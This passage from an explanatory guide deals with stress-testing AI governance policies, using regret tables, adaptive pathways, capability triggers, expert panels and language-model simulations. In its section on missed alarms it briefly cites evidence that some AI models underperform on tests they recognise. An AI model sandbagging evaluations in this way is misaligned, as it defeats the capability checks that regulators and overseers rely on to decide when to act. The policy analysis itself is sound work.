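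She can use it to work out how likely the dangerous conditions would have to be to justify the combination. If the combination prevents 40 units of harm on average when AI is fast and the office is slow, and nothing otherwise, it is worth its extra cost of 4 if those conditions are more than 4 / 40 = 10% likely. She doesn't need a probability for each of the 1,000 futures, only a view on whether this chance is above 10%.

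The share of futures in which a policy fails depends on how the futures were sampled, so it is not itself the probability that the policy will fail. Licensing failed in 24% of futures drawn evenly from the ranges the officials chose. If they had extended the range for lead time to 96 months, licensing would have failed more often, though nothing about the real world would have changed.

The results also depend on the equations used to estimate how much harm occurs under each law. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) emphasises using several models and working on them with the people affected. The ministry could use one model in which developers obey the licensing law and another in which some hide their training runs or move abroad. If a policy does well only in the first model, its success depends on developers obeying the law.

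### Has anyone done this for AI governance?

*Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, based on a 2022 talk, introduces policy researchers to model-based methods, including the search for policies that hold up in especially vulnerable scenarios. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and suggests testing rules in models before governments adopt them. It argues that such models are useful for revealing side effects and the ways people adapt to a rule, rather than for making predictions.

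*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) applies the idea to emergencies. A capability here is something a government can do, such as restoring a power grid after a cyberattack. The paper argues that a broad set of AI scenarios would call for far more capabilities than any government could afford. It recommends giving priority to those that are useful in many scenarios and to cheap protection against the worst ones, with robust decision making as one way to choose. It warns that governments may otherwise react to whichever risk is getting attention.

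Nobody appears to have published a full application of robust decision making to AI governance, with a model, many computed futures, a search for failures and a revised policy. The method has been used for other technologies. For example, *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a 2025 study that used it to evaluate state support for nuclear programmes in Britain. The case for using it on AI therefore depends on its record in other fields, and it is still unknown whether it would give a ministry advice that a nine-cell table could not.

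### Finding where university AI policies break down

A smaller study shows that officials can run existing rules through scenarios without inventing figures for harm. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) tested the published rules of five universities in Western Australia to find the breakpoint, the level of AI capability at which the rules no longer specify who should decide a case and how.

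He wrote 15 scenarios in five groups. Each group follows one kind of activity through three levels of AI involvement. At the first level, augmentation, a student might use AI to help draft an essay. At the second, delegation, the AI writes the assignment for her. At the third, autonomous substitution, it completes her assessments for a whole semester. Because only the AI's role changes within a group, a change in the result is easier to attribute to that role than it would be with three unrelated stories.

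Five universities and 15 scenarios make 75 cases. Poudyal collected 133 public documents and fixed the documents, scenarios and scoring rules on 20 July 2026, before he judged any case. This prevented him from adjusting the rules to get a result he liked. For each case, he gave a score from 0 to 3 on six questions:

- Do the documents recognise the situation?
- Does a named person have the authority and criteria to decide?
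- Are the rules compatible with each other?
- Can an affected person follow a procedure?
- Do the documents protect the rights at stake?
- Can the university notice changes and revise its rules?

He counted a case as governed only if the documents met a minimum on each question that mattered for it. They could do this by giving a complete answer or by giving a named person criteria, a procedure and a route for review. He did not add up the scores because a high total could hide that nobody has the power to decide, and good principles don't help a student who can't find out where to appeal.

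| Level | Governed | Not governed |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 16 | 9 |
| Delegation | 4 | 21 |
| Autonomous substitution | 0 | 25 |

The breakpoint depended on the activity. Four of the five universities had rules that could handle an AI writing an assignment, probably because universities have people and procedures for dealing with cheating. All five could handle an AI that remembers a student's work within one course, but none could handle one that combines a student's data across courses. None had rules that fully covered an AI that represents a student, or even one that privately helps a student follow a lecture.

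The most common failure was weak authority, which occurred in 50 of the 55 cases that were not governed. In these 50, the documents named someone, such as a lecturer or a committee, but did not give them enough criteria or a clear enough procedure, so appointing more people would not fix the problem. The other five cases narrowly missed the standard.

The results depend heavily on the threshold for weak authority, which was the only serious failure in 30 of the 50 cases. A slightly more lenient standard would have moved those cases close to being governed. Poudyal scored every case himself, and he says that others need to repeat the scoring and that the thresholds need sensitivity tests. He also read only public documents, so a university with good internal procedures could look unprepared. The result for autonomous substitution is the least surprising, since he designed those scenarios as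 extreme conditions. The decline from 16 to 4 is more informative, because universities may face delegation soon.

The study tests one set of rules against rising levels of AI capability, so it doesn't show which new policy would be best. The ministry could extend it by testing both of its drafts in the same three scenarios. In the first, a criminal uses a model for advice on a cyberattack. In the second, he tells the model to carry out the attack, and in the third, the model attacks without anyone asking it to. For each draft, officials would ask who has to act, under what power and by what procedure. The liability draft might fail in the third scenario if it requires a person who intended or foresaw the harm. The licensing draft might fail there too if the model is still in training and nobody has applied to release it.

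### Invented scores, chosen scenarios and hidden probabilities

Critics can fairly object that a regret of 15 is the difference between two guesses but looks like a measurement. Nobody knows whether licensing would leave harm at 35 or 45 in a steady world. The problem gets worse when the results are passed on, because a minister may see only the final ranking.

Some errors don't change how the options rank, though. If the officials overestimate harm in the fast world by 20 for every option, the regrets stay the same. If they overestimate every figure in the table by half, every regret rises by half and the ranking stays the same. Errors that affect one option more than another, such as too much confidence in licensing, can change the ranking. The officials should therefore spend more time on what each law would change than on how dangerous the world will be.

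A sensitivity check shows which guesses matter. In the first table, liability wins if licensing's harm in the fast world rises from 50 to only just over 65, while the slow-world figure would have to rise from 30 to more than 45. If the officials think the fast-world figure could be between 40 and 70, they should report that range and tell the minister that liability wins near the top of it.

They should also change several figures at once, because checking one at a time can miss combinations that change the result. Suppose licensing's harm is 38 in the slow world and 58 in the fast one. Neither figure reaches its own limit, but together they raise licensing's largest regret to 23 and reduce liability's to 22, so liability becomes the better choice by one point.

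Regret also depends on which scenarios are in the table. Without the fast world, liability would rank first in the first comparison, with a largest regret of 5 against 15 for each of the others. A ministry that left out fast progress as too unlikely would therefore have decided the ranking before anyone scored an option. Including a far-fetched scenario can also change the ranking, because that scenario alone can determine an option's largest regret. Ranking the options again with each scenario left out in turn would reveal both problems.

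Adding an option can matter just as much, even if nobody would choose it. Suppose the licensing office opens slightly late, so that licensing's harm in the fast world is 60. Licensing still ranks first, with a largest regret of 15 to liability's 20. Now an official adds a fourth option, repealing the existing AI laws, with harm of 5 in the slow world, 60 in the steady one and 120 in the fast one. Repeal's largest regret is 60, the worst in the table. But its low harm in the slow world raises licensing's largest regret to 25, while liability's remains 20. Liability now ranks first, although the harms from licensing and liability are the same as before.

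Many people would call this a defect in the rule, since the case for repeal has no obvious bearing on the choice between licences and lawsuits. Defenders can reply that a good result from repeal shows how much the ministry would give up in the slow world by regulating. That defence works only if repeal is a realistic choice. The ministry should therefore agree on its list of options before scoring them, and compare the worst harm under each option, which doesn't change when someone adds another option.

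The hardest objection is that the three worlds may not be equally likely. Averaging across them gives each a probability of one third. Choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest uses no probabilities, but a ministry that follows this rule still acts as if the worlds that produce the largest regrets were likely enough to matter.

The hidden assumption can be worked out. Suppose the steady and fast worlds are equally likely, and licensing is on time. The option with the lowest expected harm then depends on how likely the slow world is:

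| Chance of the slow world | Lowest expected harm |
|---|---|
| Below about 64% | Licensing |
| About 64% to 75% | Liability |
| Above 75% | No new rule |

Two officials who put the probability of the slow world at 20% and 55% can still agree on licensing. If one of them puts it at 80%, they disagree about policy too, and the ministry should ask what evidence could settle the disagreement.

Forecasts can help with this as long as nobody treats them as more precise than they are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using them to structure a range of scenarios rather than planning around a single estimate, and warns against building plans on futures that are comfortable and seem probable. Here the slow world is the comfortable one, because the ministry would have to do the least in it. But an official who declines to estimate its probability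 still makes an assumption about it when she recommends a policy. If she recommends licensing because it keeps expected harm low, and considers the other two worlds equally likely, she is assuming that the chance of slow progress is below 64%.

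## How are policies that change with capability compared?

The policies the ministry has compared so far (licensing, liability and no new rule) either start on a set date or never start. A government can instead commit to a rule of the form "if we observe X, we do Y". For example, the ministry might pass a law that requires developers to have licences only once AI reaches a stated level on an agreed test. The exercise would then treat this rule as the policy option, and whether and when licensing begins in a given scenario would be one of the results.

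This removes part of the dual-role problem, because scenario writers no longer decide which futures contain licences. They set the path of AI capability, and licences appear wherever it reaches the stated level. The same approach would help with the ten-world example, where governments signed treaties mostly after incidents. Designers could turn that pattern into a rule, "after a major incident, open treaty talks", and run all ten worlds with and without it.

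A rule that requires licences once AI reaches a set capability level takes effect in the worlds with the most capable AI. An official who compared those worlds with the rest would confuse the effect of the licences with the effect of the AI, so she has to compare each world with and without the rule. The rule could also change the capability path itself if developers hold a model just below the level to avoid needing a licence.

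Later ministers may also ignore the rule or rewrite it. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) point out in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* that policymakers respond to events as they unfold, so policymaking becomes "part of the storyline". The ministry can choose what it promises today, but whether later ministers keep that promise is still a driver.

### Adding a rule to the regret table

The ministry can add the rule to its earlier regret table. Suppose monitoring AI costs 1 unit, and licensing under the rule starts slightly later than it would if the ministry acted now. The figures are again invented, and regret is shown in brackets.

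| Option | Slow world | Steady world | Fast world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License now | 30 (15) | 35 (0) | 50 (0) | 15 |
| Liability | 20 (5) | 40 (5) | 80 (30) | 30 |
| License when AI reaches the level | 16 (1) | 37 (2) | 55 (5) | 5 |
| No new rule | 15 (0) | 50 (15) | 100 (50) | 50 |

The rule does best because it does almost nothing in the slow world and almost as much as immediate licensing in the other two. But this assumes that the ministry gets a warning in the fast world and acts on it. If either fails to happen, harm there is 101 instead of 55. If the chance of such a failure is above 10 / 46 = 22%, the rule's average regret in the fast world exceeds 15, and licensing now is the better choice.

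Licensing by mistake in the slow world would matter much less, because it would raise harm from 16 to at most 31. The ministry should therefore put most of its effort into finding out whether it would get a warning in time and act on it.

### Pathways in Dutch water planning

Haasnoot and colleagues developed their method for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, where the sea may rise by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100. They start with scenarios that contain no new policies. They then estimate how long each possible measure would keep meeting the plan's targets. The conditions under which a measure stops meeting those targets are its tipping point. The date when those conditions arrive, which they call the measure's sell-by date, differs between scenarios.

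Planners track signposts, such as the sea level or the area of farmland, and start an action agreed beforehand when a signpost reaches a set value, called a trigger. The possible sequences of measures are laid out like a metro map. Each line is a measure and ends at that measure's tipping point, and planners can change to another line at the stations.

Haasnoot and colleagues use the example of the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with water in dry periods. They estimated that current policy would be sufficient for about 30 years, and that improving it would add about ten more. A small rise in the lake's level, using existing infrastructure, would work until sometime between 2050 and 2060. The largest rise they considered would work beyond 2100, but they saw no reason to start with it, since it might not be needed and the government could still do it later.

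Some choices rule out others. If the government prevents floods by installing bigger pumps and keeping the lake at its present level, it can no longer store extra water by raising the lake's level. It can keep that option open for now by restricting what people build outside the dikes.

The dates came from expert judgement and earlier modelling, and they depend on the target. Newer results suggested that current policy might be enough for about 50 years, rather than 30, if the aim was to limit water shortages to one every ten years. An AI ministry with a vague target, such as "keep AI safe", could not work out any sell-by dates.

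### A pathway for AI

Suppose the ministry's target is at most five serious AI-assisted attacks a year on essential services. The ministry begins with current rules and a duty to report incidents. Parliament also passes a licensing power that the ministry can activate later. The first signpost is the 50% time horizon of the best models.

When the time horizon reaches the trigger, the ministry starts setting up its licensing office, and a year later developers need licences. Licensing keeps attacks within the target until its tipping point, when criminals can download equally dangerous models from abroad. The ministry watches for this with a second signpost, the number of months downloadable models lag behind licensed ones. Before that gap closes, the ministry has to switch its main effort to protecting hospitals, banks and power stations. If capability grows slowly, it may never need to go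 beyond reporting.

If the ministry lets developers publish the weights of their best models while it waits, it can't follow part of this pathway later, because a licence can't recall the copies. Training inspectors early costs little and makes the pathway easier to follow, because the office can open sooner.

A law's wording can also stop covering what AI can do before attacks exceed the target. The breakpoint Poudyal looked for in university rules is this kind of tipping point. For example, if a university's rules covered AI that helps a student but not AI that acts for her, the university could use early signs of students delegating work to AI as its trigger for rewriting the rules.

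### Setting the trigger early enough

A ministry that waits until licensing is needed will be late by the whole lead time. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate*, find the last moment for a decision by counting back from the tipping point. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is:

trigger level = critical level / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

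Suppose licences must be in force before AI can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. If the lead time is 12 months and the time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon doubles three times while the office is being set up, so the trigger is 160 / 2³ = 20 hours. The table gives the trigger for other lead times and for the three estimates of the doubling time used earlier.

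| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 119 hours | 95 hours | 79 hours |
| 6 months | 88 hours | 57 hours | 39 hours |
| 12 months | 49 hours | 20 hours | 9 hours |
| 24 months | 15 hours | 2.5 hours | 33 minutes |

METR considers its time-horizon measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so a ministry with a 12-month lead time that chose the 49-hour or 20-hour trigger could not yet reliably tell when a model had reached it. The 9-hour trigger is within the reliable range, but Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, may already have passed it. For a statute that takes two years, the four-month estimate gives a trigger of 2.5 hours, which GPT-5 passed in August 2025.

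The ministry has to choose one trigger without knowing which doubling time is right. Suppose the time horizon is now 12 hours, the lead time is 12 months, and the ministry sets the trigger at 20 hours. The results of this rule then depend on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | AI reaches the trigger | Licensing starts | AI reaches 160 hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Month 5 | Month 17 | Month 26 | 9 months early |
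| 4 months | Month 3 | Month 15 | Month 15 | On time |
| 89 days | Month 2 | Month 14 | Month 11 | 3 months late |

Lowering the trigger further would not help much in the fastest world. Even if the ministry started today, licensing would begin in month 12, a month after it was needed. A shorter lead time would help more. If the ministry could open the office within about eight and a half months of the trigger, licensing would be on time in all three worlds.

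Shortening the lead time also makes a wrong guess about the doubling time less serious. With a 12-month lead time, the highest trigger is about five times the lowest, but with six months it is only a little over twice as high. The ministry can wait for better evidence before acting, though it then needs tests that work on longer tasks. The lead time should include the time to run those tests and publish the results. Adding two months for testing would lower the 20-hour trigger to 14 hours.

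The formula assumes steady growth. Sea level and land use change gradually, so the Dutch planners could accept a sell-by date that was wrong by ten years. AI may develop less steadily. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns policymakers to expect abrupt changes in how a system performs, with effects that spread quickly to connected systems. Designers could therefore include a scenario in which the time horizon jumps from 10 hours to 160 between two rounds of tests, so that a trigger set anywhere between those values gives no warning.

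### False alarms and missed alarms

Haasnoot and colleagues' tests for a signpost include the risk of false alarms (signals to act when action is unnecessary) and missed alarms (no signal when action is needed). They also ask whether planners can measure the signpost, whether it leaves enough time to respond, whether decision-makers will find it convincing, and whether it is connected to the institutions that have to act.

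Measurement error can make the ministry's signal arrive early or late. ErnestScribbler found that one systematic error could shift METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or almost five months if time horizons double every four months.

Lowering the trigger reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. Suppose the ministry tries three triggers in the same 100 futures, and a missed alarm counts as a loss of 40 units.

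| Trigger | False alarms | Missed alarms | Total cost if a false alarm costs 10 | Total cost if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 40 | 2 | 480 | 880 |
| 20 hours | 20 | 10 | 600 | 800 |
| 49 hours | 6 | 30 | 1,260 | 1,320 |

The best trigger is 9 hours if the penalty for a false alarm is set at 10, and 20 hours if it is set at 20. Testers can estimate how often each kind of error will happen, but ministers have to decide how bad each would be.

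Better signposts can reduce both errors. The Dutch programme tracks how often its storm barriers close and how often operators get an alarm to prepare for closing. Alarms are more frequent than closures, so they are likely to show a trend sooner. For AI, the equivalent might be attacks that defenders stopped. The programme also combines data from ten rivers, because a trend is easier to detect across many measurements than in one. The ministry could combine several tests of AI capability in the same way.

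It could also track both causes and damage. A time horizon gives an early signal but little information about harm. A minister would find a count of successful attacks more convincing, but there may be no lead time left by the time that count rises.

Some missed alarms may be deliberate. A developer could split its training runs or release a model just under the trigger. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) also cites evidence that some models underperform on tests they recognise. Mehta's proposal borrows from Basel III, the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Safeguards would normally tighten as the average of recent measurements rose, with the average taken over weeks to a few quarters to match the pace of AI. A model that crossed a published danger level would face stricter controls at once.

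One of Mehta's measures multiplies a model's training compute by scores for its autonomy and its reach. Both scores are relative to the leading systems, so an unchanged model would score lower as its rivals advanced, even though it was no less dangerous. A ministry that wanted a stable trigger would need a fixed scale. Mehta proposes the scheme as a voluntary pilot, and nobody has tested it.

### How often do agencies revise their rules?

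A pathway depends on officials returning to a rule years after they wrote it. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, studied how often American agencies do this. In five of the 32 initiatives they examined, the government had committed in advance to re-evaluating a rule and had gathered new evidence for the re-evaluation. These five covered air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

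Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without seeking new evidence. The road safety agency studied the effects of its past rules but apparently did not use the results to change them.

McCray and colleagues looked for agencies that reviewed their rules, using reports and asking lawyers and officials for examples. Their sample therefore doesn't represent government as a whole, and the share among ordinary rules is probably lower than five out of 32.

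Air pollution standards are an example of policy designed to be revisited. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review each standard every five years. The agency often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after someone sued. Even so, it changed its standard for airborne particles three times after 1980. It changed both how much it allowed and what it measured, moving from all suspended particles to the small ones that do the most harm to health.

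AI rules may need the same kind of change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers plan to update a threshold's value and, if necessary, replace its metric. For example, a law based on training compute might have to switch to tested capability once developers can build dangerous models with much less compute.

A five-year review cycle would be far too slow for a capability that doubles every four months, since it would double 15 times between reviews. A better model is aviation, where an accident triggers a review. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps investigators ready to examine every civil air accident. Congress made the board independent of the transport department in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft.

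In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues also found that the pressure for such programmes came from outside the agencies, often from Congress. An exercise that assumes the ministry will revise its own law on schedule is therefore optimistic, so designers should include a version in which the review never happens.

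### Does anyone act when AI reaches the trigger?

AI developers have written rules like this for themselves in safety frameworks, which set levels of dangerous capability and describe what the company will do when a model reaches them. Two events in 2026 show how reliable such promises can be.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its framework that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause is therefore least likely when rivals are close, which is also when a company has the most reason to cut corners. An exercise that treated the old pledge as fixed would have overestimated safety in scenarios with close rivals.

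OpenAI acted on its own trigger, at least in part. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at that level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI began releasing a restricted version two days later.

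This is evidence that a company will announce an awkward result and limit access, but weaker evidence about whether it would give up a release altogether. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High" risk for cyberattacks in February, about seven months before it announced the Critical level. If a government had responded in February by starting a 12-month licensing process, it would still have been about five months from finishing when the Critical level was announced.

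In both cases, the same company measured the danger, would have borne the losses from acting on it, and could rewrite the rule. Mehta suggests a compromise for governments, also taken from banking. A regulator would publish an index of how fast AI is advancing and would have to respond to it publicly, but would still make the final decision. This would make it harder for the regulator to ignore a trigger quietly, but it could still do nothing if it explained why.

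An exercise should therefore test whether people take the promised action, rather than assume they will. Organisers could give players the rule, a test result above the trigger and a reason to hesitate, such as a foreign rival two months behind. They could randomly assign groups to face a close or a distant rival. Observers would record who declared that AI had reached the trigger, how long this took, and whether anyone avoided acting by questioning the test.

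The results could then go back into the regret table. Suppose the tests detect the danger 95% of the time, officials then declare it 90% of the time, and ministers then act 80% of the time. The rule works in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 68% of cases and fails in 32%. That is above the 22% limit, so the ministry should license developers now. Even with perfect detection, the failure rate would be 28%, still above the limit, because most of the failures come from officials and ministers.

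### The case for stable rules

Schiff (2026) notes in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* that companies have repeatedly asked for clear and consistent AI rules. A developer that knows which tests it will face in three years can hire staff and design its models accordingly. McCray and colleagues add that a rule is harder to enforce fairly if the government may soon relax it. Some officials told them that their agencies could barely afford to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones.

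Each review also gives companies another chance to weaken the rule. McCray and colleagues suggest that public-interest groups may fear being at a disadvantage if they have to argue over the same rule repeatedly. If companies had a one in five chance of weakening the rule at each review, their chance of succeeding at least once in five reviews would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Public-interest groups could use the same reviews to strengthen the rule, but they usually have less money for lawyers and technical experts.

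But a fixed law isn't always predictable. The EU set dates for the AI Act's high-risk duties and then postponed the first of them by 16 months. Companies might have been better able to predict the duties under a published trigger, because they could have followed the measurements. Schiff also points out that too much stability can make a law obsolete, and that the popularity of generative AI in late 2022 largely surprised European policymakers.

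A government can combine the two by keeping the duty stable and changing only the test. For example, the law would always require a licence for dangerous models, while an independent body updated the definition of "dangerous". Some rules need no trigger, such as the AI Futures Project's proposed nine-month delay before companies may use a model to automate AI research.

To compare stable and adaptive rules fairly, designers should include the cost of each revision. Suppose the ministry revises its trigger rule four times in the fast world, and each revision costs firms 3 units. If the ministry counts those costs as harm, the rule's total there rises from 55 to 67 and its regret from 5 to 17. Immediate licensing, with a largest regret of 15, then becomes slightly better. This assumes that the ministry never has to revise the licensing law, but tests written for this year's models would probably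 need revising too.

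## Can expert panels and language models compare policies reliably?

The figures in a regret table have to come from someone's judgement. The ministry could ask a panel of experts or a language model, which is cheaper and can answer thousands of questions. Either can rank the policies, but how far to trust the ranking depends on whether anyone has checked the method against real events or only against other people's opinions.

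### Rating what will happen and what should happen

In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions separately over several rounds, usually to reach a consensus. A Policy Delphi instead maps where they disagree. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi on European AI governance, run in 2024 while the EU was deciding how to implement the AI Act.

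Of the 203 experts invited, 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both. Most participants were academics, think-tank staff or EU officials, and at most three came from industry. In the first round, the panel rated statements about the future for probability and desirability, each on a five-point scale. The second-round questions were mainly about how important various measures were.

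| Statement | Share who thought it likely | Share who thought it desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 81% | 0% |
| Robust global governance of AI exists by 2030 | 28% | 86% |
| Safety concerns lead to severe limits on larger models | 14% | 48% |
| EU rules hinder innovation and drive companies away | 19% | 5% |

Some policies, such as limits on large models, can be both a driver in the scenario's background and an option to test. The probability rating helps designers decide how often these limits should appear in the background, and the desirability rating helps them decide whether to test them. A single rating of how "promising" the limits are would mix the two judgments.

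EU legislators shouldn't drop limits on large models just because the panel thinks such limits are unlikely, because the experts are partly predicting what those same legislators will choose.

The desirability ratings show how much experts want a policy, not what effect it would have. An expert may want global governance because it would prevent accidents or because she thinks it fair, and the panel was not asked how many accidents it would prevent. Some statements also assume that the policy succeeds. For example, the panel rated the desirability of "robust" global governance. Almost anyone would prefer robust institutions to weak ones, so the rating is little evidence of whether a particular treaty would work.

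The share of experts who call a scenario likely isn't its probability either. If 28% of a panel thinks global governance is likely, the probability of global governance could still be 10% or 40%. To weight the scenarios, the ministry would have to ask each expert to estimate their probabilities.

In the second round, 84% considered enforcement resources important for keeping the AI Act up to date, compared with 61% for a technology-neutral definition of AI and 50% for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that enforcement matters more than drafting. The ministry could therefore test its licensing law with a large and a small budget. In addition, 80% opposed relying on industry self-regulation, though this result might have been different if more people from industry had taken part.

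The form of a question also affected the experts' answers. Several stressed citizen participation in their written comments, but the panel put it last when it had to rank priorities. Experts were not asked to revise their first ratings in the second round, so we can't tell whether they would have changed their minds after seeing one another's arguments.

### Conditional forecasts

The ministry could get closer to a policy's effect with conditional forecasts, asking forecasters how many serious AI-assisted attacks there will be next year if the licensing law passes and how many if it fails. Lifland made the same kind of forecast by estimating how long AI would take to get from the automated coder to dangerous capability under each of three policies.

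*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes how separate forecasts for each decision can avoid a problem with single forecasts. A single forecast of 40 attacks might frighten parliament into passing a law that prevents them, which would make the forecast wrong. But with separate forecasts, only the one for the decision parliament takes can be checked. If the law passes, nobody will find out how many attacks there would have been without it.

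Even perfect forecasts can be confounded, like the averages in the ten-world example. Suppose parliament usually acts after a major incident.

| Before the vote | Chance | Chance that the law passes | Attacks with the law | Attacks without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No major incident | 70% | 10% | 6 | 10 |
| Major incident | 30% | 80% | 30 | 40 |

A forecaster who knew all these figures would predict about 25 attacks if the law passes and 13 if it fails. Both forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes the law seem to double the number of attacks, when it actually prevents 4 in one case and 10 in the other. This happens because the forecasts show what to expect after observing whether the law passes, not the effect of imposing it.

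*Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013) adds that analysts can better estimate a policy's effect by using what they observed before the government intervened, such as the price of coffee before the government fixed it.

The ministry can apply this by specifying in the question what happens before the vote. If it asks, "If there is no major incident before the vote and the law passes, how many attacks will follow?", the answer is 6, compared with 10 without the law. But someone has to identify the right circumstances, and each one adds forecasts that nobody can check. With one circumstance there are four forecasts, and only one can be compared with a real result. Asking just before the vote also helps, because forecasters then know most of what legislators know.

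Another remedy is to leave part of the decision to chance. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes markets in which people trade on forecasts of what would happen under each possible action, and a rule turns those forecasts into a decision. If the rule always picks the action with the best forecast, traders may have reason to lie. If a trader makes licensing look bad enough to be rejected, that forecast is never tested.

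A rule that gives every action some chance of being chosen can remove this incentive, even if the rule strongly favours the action with the best forecast. Suppose licensing has a 5% chance of being chosen. Paying traders 20 times as much for accurate licensing forecasts when it is chosen gives them the same average reward as if it were always chosen.

Random selection also separates a law's effects from the circumstances that led to it. The ministry could ask forecasters what would happen "if the lottery selects licensing", since an incident can't influence a lottery. Parliament is unlikely to choose a national law by lottery, but a regulator that can audit only 20 of 40 developers in its first year could draw lots to choose them. Forecasters could then predict how outcomes will differ between audited and unaudited developers, and the regulator could check the predictions for both groups.

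### Stories with and without a law

Researchers have also used language models to imagine a policy's effects. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4, now an old model, write short stories set in the United States in 2029 about harm from AI in the news media. GPT-4 then rewrote each story as if Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires transparency about AI, were in force. Each story and its rewrite are paired branches that differ, at least in principle, only in the law.

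Two of the researchers checked whether the stories showed the intended harms and dropped 11 of the 50 types of harm. That left 117 pairs of stories, which 234 people in the United States rated. On a five-point scale, the average severity rating fell from 3.66 to 3.28 with the law. Ratings fell more for harm to jobs, by 0.63, and did not change significantly for security or social cohesion.

In one story, a reader named Mary feels trapped by one-sided political news. In the second version, labels reading "AI-generated" prompt her to look for articles by human authors, and she makes up her own mind. Raters scored this version 2 points less severe. But GPT-4 wrote the story so that Mary notices the labels and acts on them, which means the raters were judging a case in which the law had already worked. A legislator would need to find out whether readers would respond that way.

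GPT-4 might also make a story milder whenever someone asks it to consider any new law. A ministry using this method could test for this by adding a third version with an irrelevant law, such as one on parking, and checking whether severity falls there too.

Barnett and colleagues checked GPT-4's stories against human ratings and present the method as a first step before experiments or pilot schemes. It can help officials notice how a law might affect people's lives, but they need to specify the harms they want the stories to cover. When the researchers asked only for stories about well-being, GPT-4 wrote about mental harm 90% of the time and never about physical harm.

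### Searching two billion combinations

The same research group later used language models to search for combinations of policies. The options came from *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025). In that study, members of the public suggested what should be done about harms in such stories, and by whom. The researchers merged similar answers into 228 proposals across ten types of harm. A second group of people rated their agreement with each proposal and the priority it deserved.

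Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, took three of those harms: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Political manipulation alone had 31 proposals, which make 2³¹, or about two billion, combinations. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best combinations found so far, mixes them and makes small random changes. It scored each combination as:

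score = α × perceived reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. The researchers estimated the costs themselves and took public support from the earlier survey. To estimate the reduction in harm, they had language models rewrite three stories under each combination and rate the results.

The rating model was OpenAI's o3-mini, which the researchers prompted to match ratings by ordinary people. They tested it on 18 stories rated by 109 people. The correlation between the model's ratings and theirs was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. These correlations are fairly high, but they measure agreement about whole stories. A model could correctly rate one story as much worse than another and still misjudge the small difference between two policies.

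The human ratings were also an unreliable standard. In the larger set of 234 stories from the 2024 study, agreement between individual raters was only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect. Averaging over many people reduces this noise, but their impressions still aren't evidence about a law.

The choice of weights changed the recommendations considerably:

| What the score counted | Average number of proposals chosen | Average fall in severity |
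|---|---|---|
| Harm, cost and public support equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |

Going from three proposals to eleven reduced severity by only another 0.09 points. That might be a reason to avoid long lists of rules, or the models may have had little room to make a short story any milder. When the score ignored cost, two-thirds of runs included at least one proposal that an expert had judged unworkable, such as a legal ban on using AI to misrepresent facts.

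A search like this can also favour combinations that score well by luck. If the models happen to write an unusually happy ending for one combination, the algorithm is more likely to keep it. The ministry should therefore score the winning combinations again on new stories. Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived, not actual, reductions in harm, and they recommend using the results as a starting point for discussion.

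### Predictions checked against the record

In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) compared models' predictions with what happened after real policies. They collected 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents, trained models on those from before 2024, and tested them on later ones. For each document, a model had to predict whether the policy would be adopted, which of 34 kinds of actor it would affect, and whether it would help or harm them.

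A policy is a driver in the first task and an option in the last, much like in the two ratings of the Policy Delphi. The researchers checked adoption against official records. Human coders assessed the effects using cited evidence such as company filings and published expert analyses, so this standard still relies partly on expert opinion.

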